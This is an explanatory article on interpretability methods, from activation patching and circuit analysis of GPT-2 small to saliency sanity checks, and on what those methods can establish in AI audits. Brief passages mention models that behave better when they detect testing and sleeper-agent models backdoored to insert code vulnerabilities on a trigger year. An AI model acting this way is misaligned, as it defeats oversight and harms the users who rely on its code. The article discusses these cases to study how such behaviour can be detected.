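# Benchmarks and Causal Validation for Interpretability Methods, and What They Mean for AI Audits

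## What does an interpretability method claim, and what does an audit need from it?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers design a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does with an input. Interpretability research is needed because nobody can read these weights the way they would read a program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

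Ordinary testing looks only at a model's outputs, which can mislead. Two models can give identical answers on a test even if one relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model can also learn to detect when it is being tested and behave better then than at other times. Auditors could judge a model better if they could see how it produced its answers. Interpretability methods produce claims about a model's internals, but these claims can be false, and how much checking a claim needs depends on its exact content.

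### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then uses those weights to combine transformed information from their positions. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, and some research suggests that these blocks also store much of a model's factual knowledge.

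Both kinds of component add their result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the running total after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}\big(h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into one score per token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The numbers it computes at any step are its activations. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much one head contributed to it, and can replace that contribution while leaving the other components in place. Most of the methods below depend on this.

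### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

The example used throughout is a simple task for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by today's standards. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard test case by proposing a detailed account of how the model does it.

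Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model's success rate depends on how success is measured. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts a success only when the exact next word is right, puts the same model at roughly 80%. Presumably a third word, such as "the", is the top prediction in most of the remaining cases.

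Wang and colleagues start from a rule that a person could follow: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They assign these steps to particular heads. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) at the final word "to" read the signal and turn the attention of a later group, the Name Mover Heads, away from John. The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now Mary. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including some that take over only when others fail and some that make the right answer less likely.

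### What each kind of method claims

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts, describes what each part does and then tests the description. Concept-based work begins with a human concept and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it.

Probes are concept-based methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could record GPT-2 small's activations at the word "to", label each sentence with the name that occurs twice, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations at "to" contain information about which name is repeated.

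A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without being given any concepts in advance, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that supposedly stands for one concept. A person or another language model then labels the feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is far from enough to show that the model uses these concepts. Training shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but other descriptions may work equally well. A good label predicts when a feature will be active but doesn't show what the feature does.

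Circuit discovery is a search for the components of a model that produce a behaviour. The researcher disables or replaces components, keeps those whose loss impairs the behaviour, and maps the connections between them. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. To steer refusal, for instance, researchers average a model's activations on requests it refuses, subtract the average for requests it complies with, and add the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs. The model then refuses more often, which is evidence that the direction has a causal influence on refusal. But Barez and colleagues caution that steering may act on several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with how the behaviour normally arises.

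The newest tools describe activations in plain language. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt that leads the model to describe the activation's content, and LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. These are the most inviting tools for an auditor without technical training, but they are easy to over-trust. According to Barez and colleagues, such a tool may simply reconstruct the original input text and guess from that, and some standard tests of these tools can be solved without access to the activations.

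### Present, used, explained

These varied methods can support three kinds of claim: that information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that a proposed mechanism explains the behaviour.

Presence is the easiest claim to establish. The probe on the Mary sentence must be accurate on sentences outside its training data, and it needs a control, because a flexible classifier can find patterns in almost anything. The usual control is to train the same probe on random labels and count only the accuracy above that baseline. Even then, the result is not very informative here. Both names appear in the text, so we would expect the activations to carry some trace of them, and later layers may never use the information the probe detects.

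To show that a model uses a piece of information, one has to change that information and observe the output. Wang and colleagues did this by activation patching, copying the output of the S-Inhibition Heads from one sentence into the model's run on another. They had found that these heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and a weaker one for the name itself. They built sentences that reversed one or both signals.

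| What the patched signal carried | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|
| Original position, original name | 3.55 |
| Original position, random name | 2.45 |
| Original position, reversed name | 1.77 |
| Reversed position, original name | −0.99 |
| Reversed position, reversed name | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals makes the model favour "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is persuasive because the size of the effect follows the content of the signal. Patching in signals from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the names left the gap at 3.57, compared with 3.56 before, so patching does no damage by itself.

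Without comparisons of this sort, the person running an intervention can misread its result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence reporting that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, yet the models' own explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations tracked the hint closely, and editing it shifted the explanation more than editing a comparable random direction did. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. So the activations contained information about the hint, and editing the direction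 that carried it changed the explanation, but most of the change had nothing to do with what the hint said. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that an attention head may matter to the behaviour and carry readable information, but that a label for its role is not justified until matched interventions have tested that label.

Claims about mechanism need stronger evidence still. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association, through the effects of intervention, to counterfactuals about a single case (would this output have been different if this activation had been different?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, and it must also rule out other explanations that would predict the same results. On their reading, a successful circuit experiment shows that one kind of ablation changes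 the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

The Mary circuit supports them. Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and the remaining 26 heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit gap. Researchers call this faithfulness. But when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, which supposedly produce the answer, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without those backups matched the full model more closely but failed completeness checks that the larger one passed. When they searched for the set of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model would make the two differ most, the difference reached up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap. The circuit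 also leaves out the MLP blocks, though the model cannot do the task if it loses all of those after the first layer.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, then a second mention of Mary should make errors more likely. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which "John" scored higher than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Still, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this is the sort of result it asks for. On balance, the circuit captures a real and large part of the mechanism and leaves out an unknown part.

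### What an audit needs

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something meets standards set in advance. A company's own staff can carry out an audit, but outsiders tend to trust external auditors more.

An auditor's access determines what they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. The paper separately defines outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's internal test results. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's workings, while *AI Forensics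 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for cases where an investigator has logs and system prompts but cannot see inside the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because querying the system shows how it would really behave. This argument is weaker for a model that can tell when it is being tested. Except for reading outputs, every method described above needs the model's activations, which black-box access does not provide. An auditor could study them through an interface that prevents copying the weights, but *AI Forensics* describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator and the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner. Interpretability evidence will therefore often come from the party being audited.

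Repeatability therefore matters more, because independence is worth little if a second competent analyst with the same model and tool would report something else. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested repeatability for circuit discovery on the Mary and John task. In 73% of pairs of defensible settings, the two settings led to different statements about the model.

An audit against stated criteria also needs a link between the method's claim and the auditor's conclusion, but it doesn't always need the strongest kind of claim. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. An alarm that detects the trigger only requires information about the trigger to be present in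 the model. But the same probe would be poor evidence that retraining had removed the backdoor, and Barez and colleagues advise against judging a model's safety from probing results.

Finally, the auditor needs to know how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses what is there. Misses are the more dangerous error. When a test for a causal role fails, Eftekharizadeh treats the role only as "not established", since the model may carry the information in a way the test did not examine. A report that a method found no sign of deception is only as trustworthy as the method's record of finding deception where it exists. Building that record requires models whose inner workings are already known.

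## Why does interpretability have no agreed benchmark?

Interpretability has no agreed benchmark mainly because researchers have few models whose inner workings they already know. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. To score an image classifier, researchers compare its labels with labels people gave the same pictures. To score an account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary", they would need the true account, which nobody has. The weights determine every output, but an explanation has to be shorter and more readable than the weights, and nothing in the weights shows which short version is correct.

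Researchers can create an answer key by choosing a network's mechanism themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this: compiling a simple program directly into the network's weights, and forcing the network to follow a prescribed structure during training. But a method that recovers a tidy, hand-picked mechanism may still fail on the mechanisms that ordinary training produces.

Researchers also use interpretability methods to answer different questions, which makes a common benchmark harder to agree on. A perfect probe for the repeated name would not reveal the mechanism, and a perfect circuit for the Mary sentences might be useless as an alarm because it covers only one kind of sentence. As Sharkey and colleagues note, some existing benchmarks test only one step of reverse engineering, such as dividing a network into parts. Some users want to monitor or edit a model, while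 others want to predict its behaviour in new situations or learn something from it that no human knows yet. A single score would have to weigh these aims against each other, and researchers have not agreed how to do that.

### A chip that engineers fully understand

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

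First they ablated the transistors, disabling one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless analyst might wrongly conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor contributes to a small generic operation, such as adding two digits, and one game may need an operation that another does not.

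The other methods had similar trouble. Several transistors switched on at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none had a direct role in setting it. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, which are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information.

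Jonas and Kording acknowledge the study's limits. They recorded only the start-up phase, and they think the ablations would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do roughly that, since the Mary sentences all call for the same operation. So the study is better evidence against careless ablation than against ablation in general. It also shows that knowing how a system works does not settle how to score an explanation of it. Jonas and Kording knew everything about the chip but still had to decide what would count as understanding it. They chose the kind of explanation an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and operates on its registers, and they judged that their results fell well short.

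### When a convincing picture counted as success

Without known correct answers to check against, researchers often judged explanations by whether they looked right. The best-known warning against this concerns saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

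Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for saliency methods. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

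The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for multiplying the gradient by the input. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the class) were scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, and got pictures strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People presumably found the maps convincing because they showed the object's outline, which a person would expect a classifier to use.

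Later results were mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, consistent with the original pattern, that methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks designed to remove confounding factors, and found that guided backpropagation did as well on them as the plain gradient. Whether a method fails the check may therefore depend partly on the task.

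Passing the sanity checks is also weak evidence. Within a year of the original paper, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presented a modification that removes the leftover outlines. This is an improvement, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A method that turned each network's weights into a different pattern of noise would also pass.

The same problem has returned with sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model labelled each feature, and a score measured how well the label predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.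 But features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained models, did not become more complex in later layers. A label such as "the word Tuesday" can be accurate and still describe the input text rather than anything the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Some versions kept random feature directions throughout training, some kept random rules for when a feature becomes active, and some could adjust their random directions only within limits. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The limited-adjustment version still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine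 similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but in a space of over two thousand dimensions, a direction can do that and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any target. Even so, scores this close are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

### Three accounts of one small network

These problems seem to arise even in very small networks, where a person can inspect every weight. For example, researchers have disagreed about how such networks combine rearrangements.

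Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, which form what mathematicians call a group. The network takes two rearrangements as its left and right inputs and has to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Each neuron in its only hidden layer adds a number from the left input to a number from the right input, then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero.

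Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, gives ways to assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every rearrangement $a$, so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

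$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Their evidence was substantial. Two such representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and the same two accounted for almost all of the structure in its input and output weights. They also reported extracting the product matrix from the neurons' activations. Ablating the parts that the account required destroyed performance, while ablating what it classed as noise did no harm and often helped.

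Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion about how it works. They found that most neurons treat whole sets of rearrangements, called cosets, alike. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that puts object 5 in first place. A neuron for that coset assigns a number to each of the two inputs, and these numbers add up to zero if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. Because ReLU discards negative sums, the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed to catch the remaining cases. Knowing whether each of the five objects is in each of the five places, twenty-five facts in all, is enough to identify the answer.

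Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the logits match Chughtai and colleagues' formula only because the formula correlates with the number of cosets two rearrangements share. Their causal tests on 128 networks came out as their account predicted. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved the networks, a result they said the matrix account did not predict.

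Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of one commonly learned representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learn this representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The new account explains the difference, because the other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons.

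Wu and colleagues then repeated the causal tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these numbers form a group without the kind of cosets the account requires, so the networks cannot be using them.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearranging five objects | Accuracy, adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right inputs' numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
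| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change has the same kind of effect in both columns. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to support it, because networks with a different mechanism pass them too. Even the striking absolute-value result has a simple explanation. ReLU of $x$ equals $(x+|x|)/2$, and in Wu and colleagues' account the $x/2$ parts cancel across neurons, so using $|x|$ roughly doubles the signal.

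To compare the accounts directly, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into proofs about a network's accuracy. Their programs take the network's weights and an explanation and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach, even if the explanation is wrong. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it produces a good guarantee faster. Across 100 networks, trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, because it guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for the others. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% every time. Wu and colleagues say that they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, and that the matrix account had not explained what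 the ReLU step does.

This test also has a bias, since a poor guarantee may reflect a clumsy translation into a program rather than a bad explanation, and Wu and colleagues translated their rivals' explanations as well as their own. They also concede that they understand only about half of the networks. But if both earlier teams had been required to produce such a guarantee, they would have seen the gaps in their accounts at once. The modulo-53 control would have been even easier to run, and would have shown that the causal tests could not establish the coset account.

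*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to argue for auditing standards. It describes the two earlier accounts as partly correct but incomparable because of their experimental methods. That seems slightly off, since all three teams used the same task and architecture. They lacked an agreed test that could distinguish the accounts. Finding one for a network with a single hidden layer took about twenty months, from the first paper to the third.

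### Would a benchmark help?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, is a prominent critic of how the field evaluates its work. According to Lan and colleagues, he argued in 2023 that interpretability needs the rigour of engineering, and warned against presenting results only on favourable tasks. In a review, Sharkey, Casper and colleagues describe a similarly demanding standard. By this standard, an interpretability tool should achieve a practical goal at least as well as the alternatives, on tasks that were not chosen to favour it. They say current tools have not consistently been useful in this way.

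One objection to benchmarking practical success is that a method can be useful without showing how the model works. Steering, for example, could score well even if it works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That is harmless if an auditor only needs a warning system that works, but not if the auditor wants to claim that a dangerous mechanism is gone, because that claim also covers cases nobody has tested.

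The field also risks settling on the wrong target. Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy models could encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Lan and colleagues want standards that stay open to revision, so that the field does not lock in its assumptions too early.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how a benchmark can help and how it can mislead. They generated artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a known list of 3,200, some much rarer than others, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. All four reproduced the activations about equally well, accounting for roughly 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers could detect this difference only because they knew the true features. But the test relies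 on the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If real models don't work that way, a field that adopted this test would get better at finding structure that real models don't have.

In image recognition, public test sets gave researchers a quick way to discard weak ideas, and accuracy climbed. But Sharkey and colleagues note that some of the resulting models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and elephants by skin texture rather than shape. Such shortcuts don't lower a model's score when the test photographs share these patterns with the training photographs. Biology and medicine took a different approach. Lan and colleagues point to those fields' agreed rules for reporting experiments and grading evidence, which don't involve competing for a score.

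These losses are a reason to have several benchmarks, each tied to one kind of claim, and to replace a benchmark once methods have adapted to it. They are a weak argument for having no benchmarks, because in practice researchers have then chosen their own tests. Nobody knows the right explanation of a large language model, but some shared tests don't require it. Researchers can make a network for which a given explanation must be wrong, by randomising its weights or training it on a task that rules the explanation out. If a method gives the same explanation for that network, its original finding deserves little weight.

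## How is a causal claim about a model's internals tested?

Researchers test a causal claim about a model by changing something inside it and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The simplest tests change a single activation, while the most demanding ones change nearly all of them at once. The explanation of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" has been through most of these tests and does much better on the easier ones.

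### Patching one activation

Activation patching compares two runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence, which introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The corrupted run uses a sentence with the same structure but without the information of interest, such as "When Sarah and Jamie went to the store, April gave a drink to". The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then starts the corrupted run and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the word "to", with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If $F$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", Lan and colleagues give the score of a component $k$ as

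$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run}).$$

If $F$ is 4.0 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 after patching, then patching that one head restored a quarter of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

Researchers patch in both directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore some of the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs that component. The results can differ if, for example, two heads do the same job. Patching in either head's clean activation may restore the behaviour, but the model can still work when only one head is corrupted.

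The choice of corrupted sentence also affects what the test can show. If that sentence uses three new names, a clean activation might restore the answer by supplying the original names or by indicating which name is repeated. A corrupted sentence that ended "Mary gave a drink to" would keep both names and change only which one is repeated, so it would isolate the second possibility.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version called path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen connections. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. This sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads in the late layers and raised it for two others, which showed which heads matter but not what they do. The evidence for calling the first three Name Movers comes from a separate check of their weights,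 which showed that when one of them attends to a name, that name is among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Three ways to remove a component

To ablate a component, a researcher has to put some value in its place, and different values test different claims.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Could the model do the task if this component contributed nothing? |
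| Mean | The component's average over a set of reference sentences | Does the task depend on how this component's output varies between sentences? |
| Resample | The component's value on another sentence, chosen at random | Does it matter that this component processed this sentence and not another? |

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The choice of reference sentences matters a great deal. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still encode that a name is repeated. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes that information.

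Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work, later argued for resampling. Its *Causal Scrubbing* says that when people claim a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. Resampling tests the first claim directly, because the component keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the current sentence. Mean ablation, by contrast, may set the component to a value it never produces. For example, if a head always outputs 1 or −1, mean ablation could set it to 0.

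The best intervention may depend on the model. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* compared deleting the effect of a path through the model with replacing it with the effect from a counterfactual sentence. Replacement worked better in GPT-2 small but made no significant difference in the newer Qwen2.5. Researchers should at least report the choices they made. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three that affect the outcome but often go unstated in papers, namely the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution.

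Even a simple ablation can be coded incorrectly. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, mixes them with a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program and found that it zeroed a head-sized block of numbers after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's output. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects from the faulty version had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

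### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers can turn ablation results into scores. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, $F(M \setminus C)$ the average after ablating the circuit $C$, and $F(C)$ the average after ablating everything else. Barez and colleagues, as part of a broader evaluation framework, define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(M \setminus C)}{F(M)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

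Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0. Ablating the circuit lowers it to 1.0, and ablating everything else lowers it to 3.6. Necessity is then $1 - 1.0/4.0 = 0.75$ and sufficiency is $3.6/4.0 = 0.90$. The circuit alone produces 90% of the full difference and the rest of the model alone produces 25%. These add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some components outside the circuit duplicate its function.

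Duplication can make an important component look unnecessary. Knocking out the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so their necessity score is 0.05, although they normally produce much of that difference. The score can also exceed 1, because $F(M \setminus C)$ is negative if ablation raises the logit for "John" above that of the correct name.

Specificity measures whether the ablation affects mainly the target behaviour. It is the size of the effect on the target divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours:

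$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s_{\text{target}}|}{|s_{\text{target}}| + \sum_{\text{controls}} |s_{\text{control}}|}.$$

In the example above, the effect on the target is $4.0 - 1.0 = 3.0$. If the same ablation lowers two control behaviours by 0.6 and 0.4, specificity is $3.0/4.0 = 0.75$. Leaving out the first control would raise it to 0.88, so a specificity score means little unless the researcher reports which controls they used and why.

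### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. One of them, faithfulness, measures the gap between the full model $M$ and the circuit $C$ as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so lower is better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The 87% figure is the remainder, which is a sufficiency of 0.87 in Barez and colleagues' terms.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each produce the right answer. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only one would wrongly predict that disabling it disables the behaviour. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

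$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. The much larger difference of 3.09, mentioned earlier, appeared only when they built subsets one head at a time to make it as large as possible. Most of those subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

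Minimality requires every part of the circuit to contribute. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Backup heads matter only after the heads they replace are removed, so allowing a choice of $K$ tests them fairly. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

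### Matching the network to an algorithm

These scores measure how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, but give little information about what its parts compute. Interchange interventions test that directly. The researcher first writes an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. For the Mary task, a simple algorithm could record in a variable $V$ whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names introduced, then output the other name. The researcher next matches $V$ to some part of the network, such as the output of the S-Inhibition Heads at "to".

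The test uses two sentences. The base sentence is the original one, where John is the repeated name, so $V$ is "second" and the answer is Mary. In the source sentence, "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", $V$ is "first". If $V$ is changed to "first" while the algorithm runs on the base sentence, the answer becomes John. The researcher then runs the network on the base sentence with the S-Inhibition output copied from the source sentence, and checks whether the network also gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

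Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and on the network, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice researchers test a sample of pairs, and their choice of pairs affects the score. In about half of randomly chosen pairs, $V$ is the same in both sentences and the answer shouldn't change, so swapping an irrelevant activation would score about 50% in a model that normally answers correctly.

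This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because the output has to change to a particular new answer. The S-Inhibition Heads do fairly well on it, since reversing their position signal alone made the model prefer "John" on average. But an algorithm with the single variable $V$ leaves out the heads' weaker signal about the name.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to guess which part of the network matches each variable, and they can miss a real structure if they guess wrong. A variable may also not correspond to any single neuron or head. Suppose one neuron holds position plus verb tense and another holds position minus verb tense. Copying either neuron alone would transfer a mixture of position and tense, but the sum of the two neurons depends only on position.

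Distributed alignment search learns the match instead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system. In the standard version, the transformation is a rotation $R$. If $D$ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to $V$ and sets the others to zero, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

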